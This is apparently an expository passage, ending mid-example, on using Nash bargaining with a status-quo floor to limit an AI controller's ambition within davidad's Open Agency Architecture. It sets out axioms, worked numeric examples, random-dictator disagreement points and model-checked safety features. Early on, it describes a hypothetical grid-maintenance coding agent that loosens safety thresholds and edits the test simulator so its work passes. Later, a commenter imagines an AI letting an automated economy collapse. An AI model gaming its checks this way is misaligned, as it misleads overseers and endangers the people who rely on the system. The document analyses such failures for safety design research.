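# Stakeholder bargaining with a status-quo floor as a limit on what an AI controller attempts

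## Bargaining theory and the idea of limiting optimization

Stakeholder bargaining with a status-quo floor is a proposed method for choosing what a powerful AI system should do on behalf of many people who want different things. A *policy* is a complete rule for what the system does in each situation it may meet, and the *controller* is the system that carries out the policy. Each *stakeholder*, a person or group whose preferences enter the choice, is represented by a formal *preference model* that assigns every policy a utility number. A bargaining formula from economics uses these numbers to pick one policy that leaves no stakeholder below a reference level, the *floor*. Designers usually set the floor at the *status quo*, meaning what would happen if no powerful AI acted in the world. David Dalrymple, an AI researcher who writes as davidad, included a step of this kind in a design called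 the Open Agency Architecture.

The appeal of a status-quo floor is partly fairness and partly safety. The safety argument is that a controller required to leave everyone at least as well off as before seems unlikely to change the world very much. This does not obviously follow, and explaining why requires some background on limited optimization and bargaining.

### Why a designer might want less than the maximum

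Anyone who writes a score for a controller to maximize will leave things out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about many attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. All the attributes compete for the same limited resources, so the robot eventually increases the included ones by reducing the others. The paper's example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but score only the first two. As the system optimizes, the total value of all four rises for a while, levels off and then falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under fairly general conditions, fully optimizing an incomplete objective leaves the person arbitrarily badly off, provided the neglected attributes can fall far enough.

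*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the worry to very capable systems. Suppose a utility company has a coding agent maintain the software that runs its electricity grid, and scores the agent on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent can reduce the number of outages by loosening the thresholds, and can keep passing the tests by editing the simulator. An agent that does nothing leaves the company's situation unchanged, and one that acts at random would struggle to get even one change accepted, so only a competent agent can make the changes that lead to a major blackout.

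Their main theorem sets a lower bound on how much information about the designer's true preferences a score must contain before a fully capable maximizer of that score is safe. The bound is the product of roughly the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome and the number of safe outcomes the designer would have to list before one is likely to be attainable. For the coding agent, they suggest that the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes, each taking perhaps terabytes to describe. The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome, or of one cluster of similar outcomes, carries no information about the value of the next. That assumption seems too pessimistic about human preferences, so the mechanism deserves more trust than the size of the bound.

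The same work contains a more hopeful result. Under a mild condition, however little information the score can carry, some score and some limited degree of optimization pressure together achieve more value than the world had before any AI. The limit is a penalty for straying from a set of harmless baseline policies. But the proof shows only that such a combination exists, and gives a designer no way to find it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization as a matter of principle.

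The oldest candidate for a limit on optimization is *satisficing*, which Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs define in *Satisficing* (2022) as searching for an alternative that meets an aspiration level, without optimizing. The idea comes from Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). A house seller who receives offers one at a time can fix an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon compared this to checking whether a production plan is feasible. Once the plan reaches the required payoff, there is no need to look for a better one. He also extended the idea to groups, where an outcome is satisfactory if every member's payoff reaches that member's threshold, so each stakeholder has a floor and nothing is maximized above it.

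A threshold does not restrict the means, though. *New paper* (2015), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute post announcing work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, objects that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since maximizing is a very effective way to clear a threshold. Taylor's alternative, *quantilizing*, ranks the actions in a trusted distribution (for instance, actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them) by expected utility and draws one at random from the top slice. If the slice is the top tenth, the expected harm is at most ten times that of drawing from the whole trusted distribution.

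In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers accept the intuition that gaming a score takes more optimization than doing the intended task. But they doubt that limiting optimization would be worthwhile, because it would hamper the agent's planning and execution in general.

A policy's *ambition* here means how far it pushes the world from the status quo in pursuit of its score. A designer who wants to limit ambition by satisficing needs a threshold, and a status-quo floor, which requires that nobody be worse off than without the AI, seems to supply one without much guesswork. But bargaining designs also add a rule for choosing among the policies that clear the floor, and the standard rule is a maximizing one.

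### Nash's bargaining problem

That rule goes back to Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. Two people can cooperate in several ways, and each person assigns a utility to every possible agreement. The resulting pairs of utilities form the *feasible set*. Lotteries over agreements also count as agreements, so the set is convex, meaning that any point on a straight line between two feasible points is also feasible. The *disagreement point* lists the utility each person gets if they fail to cooperate. A person's *surplus* is their utility minus their disagreement utility.

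Nash did not model offers and counter-offers. He wrote down conditions that a reasonable solution should meet, and later authors usually state them as four axioms:

- **Pareto optimality.** The rule never picks an outcome when some other feasible outcome would make one person better off and no one worse off. Such a change is a *Pareto improvement*.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping the two people leaves the problem unchanged, they receive the same utility.
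- **Invariance to rescaling.** Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive constant, or shifting their zero, does not alter which agreement the rule picks. Utility numbers of this kind represent a person's preferences over lotteries and have no natural unit.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If the rule picks an agreement and some of the other agreements then become unavailable, the rule still picks it.

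Exactly one rule satisfies all four. Writing u₁ and u₂ for the utilities and d₁ and d₂ for the disagreement utilities, it picks the feasible point, with neither person below disagreement, that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the feasible point with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible point can have u₁ + u₂ above 2, because some lottery between it and (1, 1) would then give a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger symmetric set bounded by the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. Symmetry and Pareto optimality force the choice of (1, 1) from the larger set, and independence of irrelevant alternatives then requires the same choice from the original set. With n people, the formula becomes the product of all n surpluses, as *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group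 Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) explains.

Nash's own example is a barter. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box; Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. In the solution Bill hands over everything but the box and receives everything but the hat. Bill gives up goods worth 8 to him and gets goods worth 20, a surplus of 12. Jack gives up goods worth 4 to him and gets goods worth 9, a surplus of 5. The product is 60. Some other trades, worked out from Nash's utility figures, make useful comparisons:

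| Trade | Bill's surplus | Jack's surplus | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack's pen for Bill's book | 8 | 3 | 24 | 11 |
| Nash's solution | 12 | 5 | 60 | 17 |
| The same, but Bill keeps the ball | 14 | 4 | 56 | 18 |
| All of Jack's goods for Bill's book | 20 | −2 | −40 | 18 |

Swapping the pen for the book leaves both men better off than no trade. A satisficer who used the floor as a threshold could stop there, while Nash's rule requires trading until no further trade raises the product. Without a floor, a rule that maximizes the sum of utilities does not rank the third trade above the fourth (last row), although the fourth leaves Jack worse off than no trade. Kıbrıs makes the general point that the sum-maximizing rule ignores the disagreement point, so it respects a floor only if someone adds one as a separate restriction.

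Rules other than Nash's are also defensible. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) changed Nash's axioms in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* and got a different unique solution. It gives each person the same fraction of the most they could gain over the disagreement outcome without leaving anyone else worse off than that outcome. In an example of Kıbrıs's, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff rate t, with payoffs of 1 − t and √t if they agree and zero for both if they don't. Nash's rule sets the tariff at 1/3, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule sets it at about 0.38.

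Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that Nash's solution can be derived without assuming Pareto optimality. Alongside his other axioms, it is enough to require that everyone end up strictly above the status quo, which is Roth's name for the disagreement point. Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0) and a rule picks (2, 2) when (4, 4) is feasible. If both utility scales are halved, the new feasible set fits inside the old one and still contains (2, 2). Independence of irrelevant alternatives then requires the rule to pick (2, 2) again, but invariance to rescaling requires it to pick (1, 1), which is a contradiction. A strict floor combined with those two axioms therefore forces the choice onto the Pareto frontier, which is a problem for using the floor to limit what an AI controller attempts.

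### Three parts that are easy to confuse

In textbook bargaining, the floor and the disagreement point are the same set of payoffs, because either party can walk away and neither will accept less than it would get by doing so. The stakeholders of an AI controller may be unable to walk away. The designer computes an answer for them, much as an arbitrator would, and chooses the floor, the disagreement point and the bargaining rule separately. The floor is a constraint that rules out policies. The disagreement point is the origin from which the rule measures gains. The bargaining rule is an objective that ranks the remaining policies.

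A floor changes the outcome under Nash's rule only when it binds, whereas a shift in the disagreement point can change the division even when everybody is far above the floor. In a simple example, Ann and Ben can share up to ten units of some good, and each one's utility equals his or her share. With the floor and the disagreement point both at zero, Nash's rule gives them 5 each. Raising only Ann's floor to 4 changes nothing, because she already has 5, but raising only her disagreement utility to 4 gives Ann 7 and Ben 3. Raising only her floor to 6 gives Ann 6 and Ben 4, while raising only her disagreement utility to 6 gives her 8 and Ben 2.

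All of these solutions also hand out the full ten units. A floor of 4 for Ann and nothing for Ben would allow a policy that delivers four units and leaves six in the ground, but the bargaining rule hands out those six as well.

We also need to specify whether the floor applies to expected utility or to every possible outcome. Nash uses expected utilities, and he remarks that a fair bargain might be a lottery in which only one of the two bargainers gains. Suppose a village has utility 10 under the status quo, and a policy would give it 12 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The expected utility is 10.8, so the policy passes a floor on expected utility, but it fails a floor on every outcome because the village could end up with 0.

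The same distinction appears in work on satisficing agents. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) presents a planning algorithm for an agent that does not maximize any quantity. The user specifies an acceptable region for several quantities at once, for example ten pieces of fruit in any mix of apples and oranges at no more than one euro apiece. The algorithm guarantees that the expected totals fall inside this region, though the totals from a single run can fall outside it.

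Requiring every outcome to meet a floor also causes a problem when the status quo is uncertain. If the village's status quo is worth 5 in a dry year and 15 in a wet one, even doing nothing breaks a floor of 10 in dry years. The designer has to either compare each outcome with the status quo for the same kind of year or tolerate a small probability of failure.

### Open agencies, and what the floor would have to do

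A bargaining step also needs a surrounding system that lets people inspect a policy before anything acts on it. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler argues for organizing advanced AI this way, instead of as a single agent that forms goals, plans in private and carries out its plans. In an open agency, people prompt a variety of generative models with goals, and the models propose many plans. Separate critics help compare and select plans. Other systems carry out the chosen plan in increments, under budgets and deadlines, while independent monitors watch the results and guide revisions. Drexler stresses that the model describes roles, and that very capable systems could fill any of them. One commenter objected that an organization of mostly aligned components can still generate pressure in bad directions, such as competition for larger budgets. Choosing the highest-scoring of a great many plans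 is also optimization, whoever does it. Drexler does not say how to combine the goals of people who disagree, which a bargaining rule would do.

Whether a status-quo floor makes such a system safer depends partly on whether the floor limits ambition. There is a fair case that it does, because a policy that remakes a region will probably hurt somebody, and the floor gives each of thousands of stakeholders something like a veto. The case against is that, according to Kıbrıs, every rule in his survey gives the same solution to two problems with the same feasible utilities and the same disagreement point, however much they differ physically. Opening a valve and rerouting a river are equivalent under such a rule if the utilities match, so the size of the intervention counts only where some preference model includes it.

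Whether the floor holds also depends on the accuracy of the preference models. Marklund and colleagues use the designer's true values to measure catastrophe, relative to what the world was worth before any AI. A controller has no access to true values, so it can only use the models to check the floor. An error in a model would shift the terms of a deal. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, changing only the candidate country's payoff from t to √t moves Nash's solution from a tariff of 1/2 to 1/3. If a stakeholder's model leaves out air quality, the controller can pollute the air that stakeholder breathes and still calculate that the stakeholder is well above the floor.

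## The bargaining solver in the Open Agency Architecture, 2022 to early 2023

Davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022) set out a plan for an AI system that would help end the *acute risk period*, the years in which somebody could cause a global catastrophe by building or misusing powerful AI. The name and the idea of splitting the work among separate components come from Drexler's open agency model. In comments on the draft, davidad called the plan a compromise, or a contingency plan, in case powerful AI arrives before anyone can specify human values properly. He did not intend humanity to defer to the system forever, and he expected that it would need to include very little of those values.

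The task is large, though. A footnote in the draft mentions an initial period in which the system builds infrastructure on a planetary scale, and the draft suggests a time limit of some decades for the top-level policy. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an April 2023 exposition by Kolly and Segerie that davidad proofread, gives "nanobots everywhere" and a very persuasive chatbot as examples of what the stakeholders might choose. The proposal does not call for a modest system, so any limit on ambition has to come from the steps that select the policy.

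### From wishes to candidate policies

The pipeline starts with an agenda-setting system, which helps human representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. AI services called *modellers* then use scientific data and human suggestions to write a formal model of the world, which people can review as programmers review code. Where theories conflict, the model includes a set of probability distributions, and each policy is judged by the one that gives it the worst result. If three epidemic models put the probability that a policy avoids mass deaths at 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90, the policy is judged on the 0.90. A version-control system records every edit, who has reviewed it, and where the stakeholders have agreed to disagree.

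*Elicitors* similarly help stakeholders express their preferences in the formal language of the world model, so a preference can refer only to things the model contains. Some elicitors search for futures that satisfy every preference written so far but that people would hate, because each one reveals a missing preference. The preference models have their own version control because they depend on the world model and need rewriting when it changes. For example, if the modellers split "farmland" into irrigated and rain-fed land, somebody has to restate every preference about farmland.

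*Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture* (Turan, Collins and colleagues, May 2023) describes a much simpler version for early trials. Participants name the features of a decision that they care about, and the system proposes a measure for each, such as the Gini coefficient for fairness. Participants then adjust sliders, whose weights add up to one, and watch the ranking of some sample decisions change on a line from worst to best. A status-quo floor would also require placing the present situation on that line, which the procedure does not include.

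Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error, then searches inside the world model for policies that perform well under various weightings of the preferences. In Nash's example of a barter between Bill and Jack, the best trade depends on the weighting. With a weight of 0.3 on Bill's utility and 0.7 on Jack's, the best trade is the same as under Nash's rule. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the best trade is Bill's book for everything Jack owns, which raises Bill's utility by 20 and lowers Jack's by 2. Swapping the pen for the book is not the best trade under any weighting, because Nash's trade is better for both men.

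This kind of search tends to discard modest policies before any bargaining starts, even when they would meet a status-quo floor. A modest policy stays in the search only if some preference model assigns value to modesty or a safety requirement rules out the more ambitious alternatives.

### What a policy must pass before bargaining

The safety requirements are *features*, numbers that the checker computes from a whole course of events. Each feature is zero at best and becomes more negative as things get worse. Davidad's *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* is that people can find an understandable set of features that can feasibly all be kept near zero, and that doing so would make an existential catastrophe very unlikely. The hypothesis does not require a full account of what is good. Kolly and Segerie report his analogy that you can protect your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels,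 without understanding music deeply.

*Safety First*, a post that collects davidad's statements on the hypothesis, includes his sketch of where such a property, which he calls Q, would lie. Everything that humanity would endorse on ideal reflection implies Q, and Q implies not killing everyone, with a wide moral gap on either side of Q. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* records that his favourite candidate in January 2023 was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". A boundary is something like a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. The formal version is a *Markov blanket*, a layer of variables that all influence between the inside and the outside must pass through. On this specification, the system could protect people from violence and pandemics, but it probably could not cure their cancer, because a tumour grows inside the boundary.

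Each candidate policy has to be checked against these features by a *model checker*, a program that searches for ways the policy could go wrong and produces a proved bound on how badly or how often it does. AI heuristics can speed up the search without affecting whether the proof is correct. If f₁, …, fₖ are the features, ε is a small tolerance and δ is the permitted risk, one way to write the test is

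P(f₁ ≥ −ε, …, fₖ ≥ −ε) ≥ 1 − δ for every distribution P in the world model.

A policy is acceptable if it has a proof of this kind. In Kolly and Segerie's account, training comes first, then model checking, then the bargaining solver, so the solver chooses only among policies that have passed. If safety were instead one more preference in the bargain, stakeholders could trade some of it away for a large enough gain elsewhere. However, their account does not fully separate safety from stakeholders' preferences. Their examples of stakeholders' wishes include not increasing people's probability of dying, and they expect the wishes to conflict and need a bargain. A working version would have to separate negotiable requirements from non-negotiable ones.

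*Thinking about maximization and corrigibility* (April 2023) lists choosing from vetted options as one of the conditions under which maximizing tends to work out well, and interprets davidad's plan as a way to keep optimization inside models that people trust. That seems right about the vetting, but the proofs cover only the listed features, and the search can push on everything else as hard as the robot that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled.

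This part of the design also contains the explicit limits on ambition. Kolly and Segerie hope that the deployed policies will be bounded in several ways, including in time and space, and they propose to bound ambition by having the policies respect the boundaries of existing entities. A commenter on davidad's draft, who had discussed it with him, thought that the design depends mostly on the set of world models, which has to be pessimistic enough to exclude dangerous policies and still permit some useful ones. If that is possible, the commenter argued, there should be a toy example in which the only policies that pass do some new, milder kind of optimization, distinct from satisficing. Davidad reportedly agreed and had such a demonstration on his list. About two years after Kolly and Segerie's exposition, one of them said the complete lack of prototypes was the main reason for not recommending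 designs of this kind to policymakers more often.

### Where the status quo comes in

Davidad's draft describes the solver in a single sentence. The solver calculates each stakeholder's utility from deploying each policy and selects a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution, using random numbers from a verifiable source such as drand, a public randomness service. The draft's description doesn't include a floor, a disagreement point or a particular bargaining rule.

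Pareto optimality does not provide the missing status-quo floor, because the trade in which Jack loses 2 is also Pareto-optimal. The word "bargaining" suggests a disagreement point, but neither Nash's rule nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule requires that point to be the status quo.

Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), proposed that boundaries could provide the disagreement point. A person who can walk away to a protected home has a stable fallback, but a fallback that the other side can damage during the negotiation is not fixed. Davidad cites the work on boundaries by Critch and the mathematician Scott Garrabrant as grounds for optimism, but he uses it in the safety features, to restrict which policies are acceptable. He does not use it in the solver to set the zero from which each stakeholder's gains are measured.

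Turan and colleagues explain why the solver needs randomness. Suppose two stakeholders must choose one of three indivisible projects, with utilities of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and the disagreement point is (0, 0). Without randomness, Nash's rule selects (4, 4), which has the highest product of utilities, 16. A fair coin toss between the other two projects gives each stakeholder an expected utility of 5, for a product of 25, so the coin toss ranks higher under the rule. Their method first lists the Pareto-optimal decisions and then finds the best probability for each. Somebody then has to run a lottery that no party can rig. The coin toss would meet a floor of 3 on expected utility but not on the utility of every outcome, because one stakeholder always ends up with 0.

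The same roadmap mentions code davidad had already written for two stakeholders. The code's disagreement point is a random-dictator lottery, in which one stakeholder, drawn at random, makes the whole decision. So by May 2023 the solver had acquired a stated reference point other than the status quo. He used the same reference point in his August 2023 formulation.

The 2022 material comes closest to a floor in the safety specification. Asked why anyone should want a formal specification, davidad wrote that the specification, Q, should limit some of the worst things and guarantee a minimum of good ones. His example of a minimum is that "everyone has access to resources sufficient for at least their previous standard of living".

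Unlike a floor on utility, this minimum covers everyone, including people whom no stakeholder represents, but it counts only resources. A fisherman who loses his fishery and receives an equal income has kept his standard of living, even if he would much rather have kept fishing. The minimum also compares people with their own past rather than with what would have happened to them without the AI. If a household lives on 100 a year and would have reached 130 within a decade, a policy that gives it 110 passes the minimum but leaves it worse off than under the status quo. If a drought would instead have cut the household's income to 70, the minimum is more generous than a status-quo floor.

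Such a minimum also covers a case that boundaries do not. A commenter on the boundaries compilation imagined an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining it. People die, although the AI has arguably crossed nobody's boundary. A guarantee of resources would rule this out if it lasted long enough.

The draft's footnote on planetary infrastructure describes another comparison. During an initial period, the safety features would score only the *counterfactual impact* of the system's own actions, meaning the difference those actions make to the features, so a war that would have happened anyway would not count against the policy. This is close to a status-quo baseline, but it is temporary and applies to safety features. Once the period ends, the features apply to the whole course of events, and keeping them near zero may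 require the system to stop wars it did nothing to start, which gives it a reason to intervene more.

The status quo appears explicitly only at the review stage. After the solver has picked a policy, stakeholders receive reports on that policy and on the status-quo trajectory of the world. They then decide whether to deploy the policy, either by a weighted majority vote or by another procedure that a weighted majority prefers to such a vote. They can keep the status quo by rejecting the policy, but a majority vote does not guarantee each stakeholder an outcome at least as good as the status quo. If three stakeholders have voting weights of 40, 35 and 25, a policy that suits the first two can pass however much the third loses. Requiring unanimity would create something like a floor, but it would also give every stakeholder a veto.

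The vote has one advantage over any floor inside the solver, which is that the reviewers can judge by their actual preferences. A stakeholder whose preference model is wrong therefore has a chance to notice that the promised gain is not a gain, though how good a chance depends on the reports.

### Why rivals might join, and what they would have to settle

Kolly and Segerie estimate that carrying out the plan would require the major labs to stop developing larger models for at least a year, so rivals would have to cooperate. In an annex to their exposition, davidad argues that decision-makers will find it easier to join a coalition if there is a good story about how the resulting AI will be governed in a way that is "better for everyone than the status quo". He adds that this works only if decision-makers believe that the race carries a nontrivial chance of existential catastrophe even for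 the winner.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on that belief. Suppose the head of a lab values winning the race at 100, losing it at 20 and a catastrophe at 0, and thinks winning and losing are equally likely if there is no catastrophe. A lab head who sees no risk of catastrophe would then value the race at 60, and one who puts the risk at 20% would value it at 48. A coalition policy worth 50 would attract only the second.

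The status quo in this argument is the race itself, not a world in which no powerful AI acts. This baseline is a weak restraint on ambition because the more dangerous the race looks, the lower the baseline falls and the more policies count as improvements, including drastic ones.

The argument refers to "everyone", but it is addressed to people with the power to join or refuse. In his 2022 draft, Davidad likewise hopes that switching to his strategy would be a strong Pareto improvement for a coalition large enough to implement it. Neither statement gives any assurance to a village with no part in the negotiations, which would have to rely on the safety features and the standard-of-living minimum.

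Davidad gives other reasons for a coalition to form. The plan offers a positive goal, and it lets advocates of regulation appeal to fairness as well as safety. He also expects different labs to be good at different components, so that many companies and countries could contribute, as they did with the International Space Station.

Kolly and Segerie's main political objection is that the plan substitutes a negotiation for *outer alignment*, the task of giving an AI an objective that matches what people actually value. Somebody would have to choose the stakeholders, who might include countries, religions, companies and people from the future. Somebody would also have to decide how to represent and weight each one, and how to evaluate its gains and losses in every scenario. Kolly and Segerie hope that most stakeholders would put humanity's survival first and that adversarial testing would catch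 harmful demands, but they are unsure how robust the whole approach would be.

These choices can affect the result as much as the preferences do. Suppose Ann and Ben are about to split ten units equally under Nash's rule, but Ann's side persuades the organizers to count it as two stakeholders, both of whom want Ann's share to be as large as possible. The rule now maximizes Ann's share squared times Ben's, so Ann gets about 6.7 units instead of five, although nobody's preferences have changed. The promise to make everyone better off also has no definite meaning until the parties agree how to measure a loss.

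Davidad answers in the same annex that the architecture would elicit separate goals, and even separate world models, from stakeholders and then apply a bargaining solution to the Pareto frontier of policies. He adds that anyone who proposes the architecture must also say something substantive about who gets to be a stakeholder with high bargaining power, and he mentions citizens' assemblies and elected representatives. This concedes much of the objection, because the solver cannot choose the parties or their weights and can combine claims only after someone else has done so.

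Separate world models create a further problem for any floor. For example, a coastal town might support a policy that pays for a sea wall because it expects the wall to hold, while an inland city supports the same policy because it expects the wall to fail and the town's businesses to move inland. Each is above its floor by its own estimate, but one of them will do worse than it expected.

*Gaia Network*, a later proposal for reaching the architecture in small steps, treats the negotiation as a strength. It claims that only safe-AI plans that achieve outer alignment through negotiation and model-based decisions have a chance of being feasible. The claim has some merit, because a designer who writes down the values alone also decides who counts. The safety features also reduce the stakes by ruling out some outcomes before the bargaining begins. But there is still a great deal to bargain over,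 because the system may build infrastructure across the planet.

In April 2023 the bargaining mechanism was still mostly a plan. The annex to Kolly and Segerie's exposition schedules formal commitments from the labs for late 2024 or 2025 and lists a fleshed-out bargaining mechanism among the things needed first. It suggests modeling the mechanism on the S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to allocate grants.

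## Nash bargaining from a random-dictator lottery, August 2023

Davidad named a specific bargaining rule in *A list of core AI safety problems*, which he posted in August 2023. The list describes thirteen problems and how the Open Agency Architecture, which he now called Safeguarded AI, would deal with each. Under item 13, the system accepts different world models and specifications from all stakeholders and searches for a Nash bargaining solution "with respect to the random dictator policy". *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* still uses the list to classify research agendas.

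Davidad sets the disagreement point with a hypothetical lottery in which one randomly chosen stakeholder decides for everyone, as in his earlier code for two stakeholders. His only argument for combining this lottery with Nash bargaining is that the combination balances fairness and Pareto optimality.

He gives an ethical and a practical reason for wanting such a balance. The ethical reason is that he thinks anyone proposing a *pivotal process*, a course of action that decisively changes humanity's prospects with powerful AI, has a duty to make it as close as possible to a fair Pareto improvement for all citizens, "both by their own lights and from a depersonalized well-being perspective". The practical reason is that engineers, governments and other stakeholders need to feel good about what they are working on, and to cooperate without hiding their goals.

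The formula covers only part of the ethical aim. Nash's rule uses preference models, which represent what people themselves value, and nothing in item 13 measures well-being separately. A citizen who cares more about national prestige than about his health can gain under the formula while getting sicker.

### Why start from a random dictator

The lottery gives each of n stakeholders a 1/n chance of deciding, however rich or determined they are. In *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, de Clippel (2004) calls the uniform mixture of the players' favourite outcomes a natural reference point when they have equal bargaining abilities.

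Nash bargaining from a random-dictator lottery avoids comparing one person's utility with another's. Adding up utilities requires a common scale, but Nash's rule needs only a zero point for each person. *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant, 2022) describes this point as something like an achievable default world. The lottery supplies it without comparing utilities, because each possible dictator chooses by their own ranking alone.

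Suppose three citizens must choose between policy A, worth (6, 1, 1) to them, and policy D, worth (4, 4, 4). Multiplying the first citizen's numbers by ten doesn't change that citizen's preferences, but it raises A's total from 8 to 62 and D's from 12 to 48, so a rule that maximizes the sum switches from D to A. The rescaling doesn't change which policy each citizen would choose as dictator or which policy Nash bargaining selects.

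*The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015) summarizes the main results on random dictatorship from social choice theory, the study of rules for making group decisions. In the 1970s Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed that any rule that always picks a single winner from three or more options, respects Pareto optimality and never rewards lying is a dictatorship. Gibbard then allowed rules that pick a lottery. When nobody is indifferent between any two options, only the uniform random dictatorship treats voters alike, gives no chance to an option that everyone likes less than some other option, and never rewards lying. A voter can do no better than to name their real favourite, because their ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it alone decides the outcome.

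*Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) studies rules that output lotteries over sets of options. On one of its two preference domains, random dictatorships are again the only unanimous rules under which no one gains by lying. Amar (1984), in *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, applied the idea to elections in a thought experiment where each district elects its representative by drawing one ballot. A party with 20% support in each of a hundred districts would win about twenty seats, while plurality voting might give it none.

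Random dictatorship is wasteful as a final decision rule, though. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (2017) shows that its worst case can occur even when almost everyone agrees. Suppose 99 people want a clinic in the village and one wants it a mile away. If the clinic goes in the village, total travel is 1 mile. If a randomly drawn dictator decides, total travel is 1 mile with probability 0.99 and 99 miles with probability 0.01, or 1.98 miles on average.

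This is why bargaining theorists usually treat the lottery as a minimum to improve on. According to *Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (2014), both Nash's solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution give each of two players at least their expected payoff from the lottery. This property is called *midpoint domination*, and *Axiomatic bargaining theory* (2025) lists it among the field's classical and uncontroversial axioms.

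### A floor and a disagreement point

Item 13 does not specify what a dictator may choose. In the comments, Cederborg objected that a few fanatics could dominate the negotiation if a dictator were free to have the AI hurt people. Davidad replied that the random dictator should dictate only "which Pareto improvement is chosen", with improvement measured against a world without superintelligence.

With this clarification, the design has two reference points. Write uᵢ(π) for stakeholder i's utility from policy π, and sᵢ for that stakeholder's utility with no superintelligence. The floor leaves the set of policies

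F = {π : uᵢ(π) ≥ sᵢ for every stakeholder i}.

If stakeholder j is the dictator, j picks the policy πⱼ in F with the highest uⱼ. The disagreement point is the average over the n possible dictators:

dᵢ = (1/n) × [uᵢ(π₁) + uᵢ(π₂) + … + uᵢ(πₙ)].

The solver then chooses the element of F, or lottery over F, that maximizes the product of all the surpluses uᵢ − dᵢ, with no surplus negative.

Every dictator has to respect the floor, so each dᵢ is at least sᵢ, and the final bargain is at least as good as the status quo for everyone in expectation. Stakeholder i gets their favourite permitted policy with probability 1/n and at least sᵢ otherwise, so dᵢ exceeds sᵢ by at least 1/n of i's largest possible gain. This minimum is a third of that gain with three stakeholders but negligible with eight billion, though dᵢ can be higher if the other dictators' choices also benefit i.

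In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) had already applied Nash's rule to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, with the theories as the bargainers. They listed the random-dictator lottery and "doing nothing" as alternative disagreement points. Davidad uses both, with the lottery as the disagreement point and doing nothing as the floor.

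In *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat*, Soileau (2008) considers two players who know that a coin toss will pick one of them to decide if they fail to agree. The chosen player must not pass up a bargain that would help the other player without hurting the chooser. This restriction is much weaker than davidad's, because it still allows a dictator to ruin the other player for a small gain. Soileau discards every bargain worth less to either player than the coin toss, works out a new coin toss among the remaining bargains, and repeats until only one is left. Davidad's design runs the lottery once and then applies Nash's rule.

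The solver may not need the lottery, since it could measure gains directly from the status quo. de Clippel proves that Nash's rule would then give everyone at least their lottery value, provided that utility can always be shifted from one person to another at some rate. When it can't, the two designs can give different results. In de Clippel's counterexample, two people can reach (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) or any mixture of these, and the status quo is (0, 0). Measured from the status quo, Nash's rule picks (1, 1). The first person as dictator would choose (2, 0) and the second would choose (1, 1), so the lottery is worth (1.5, 0.5). No mixture improves on this for both people, so davidad's version settles on (1.5, 0.5), which gives the second person half of what they would get under the simpler rule.

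The disagreement point matters even more when interests are directly opposed. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* considers people whose ideal points all lie at one end or the other of a line, and proves that Nash bargaining returns the disagreement point, wherever on the line it is, because any move would hurt one side. In such cases, the designer who picks the disagreement point effectively picks the outcome.

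### Three citizens and five policies

In an invented example of the floor's effect, three citizens each have utility 0 under the status quo, and the controller could carry out any of five policies.

| Policy | Citizen 1 | Citizen 2 | Citizen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 10 | −5 | 2 |

Suppose first that the floor applies to every policy a lottery might draw. This rules out E, which leaves citizen 2 below 0. As dictators, the citizens would choose A, B and C respectively, so the lottery is worth (6 + 1 + 1)/3 = 8/3 to each of them. Policy D gives each citizen a surplus of 4/3 over the lottery, for a product of about 2.37. Every other permitted policy or mixture has a smaller total surplus, and therefore a smaller product, so D is the Nash bargaining solution.

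Without the floor, citizen 1 would choose E as dictator. The disagreement point moves to

((10 + 1 + 1)/3, (−5 + 6 + 1)/3, (2 + 1 + 6)/3) = (4, 0.67, 3).

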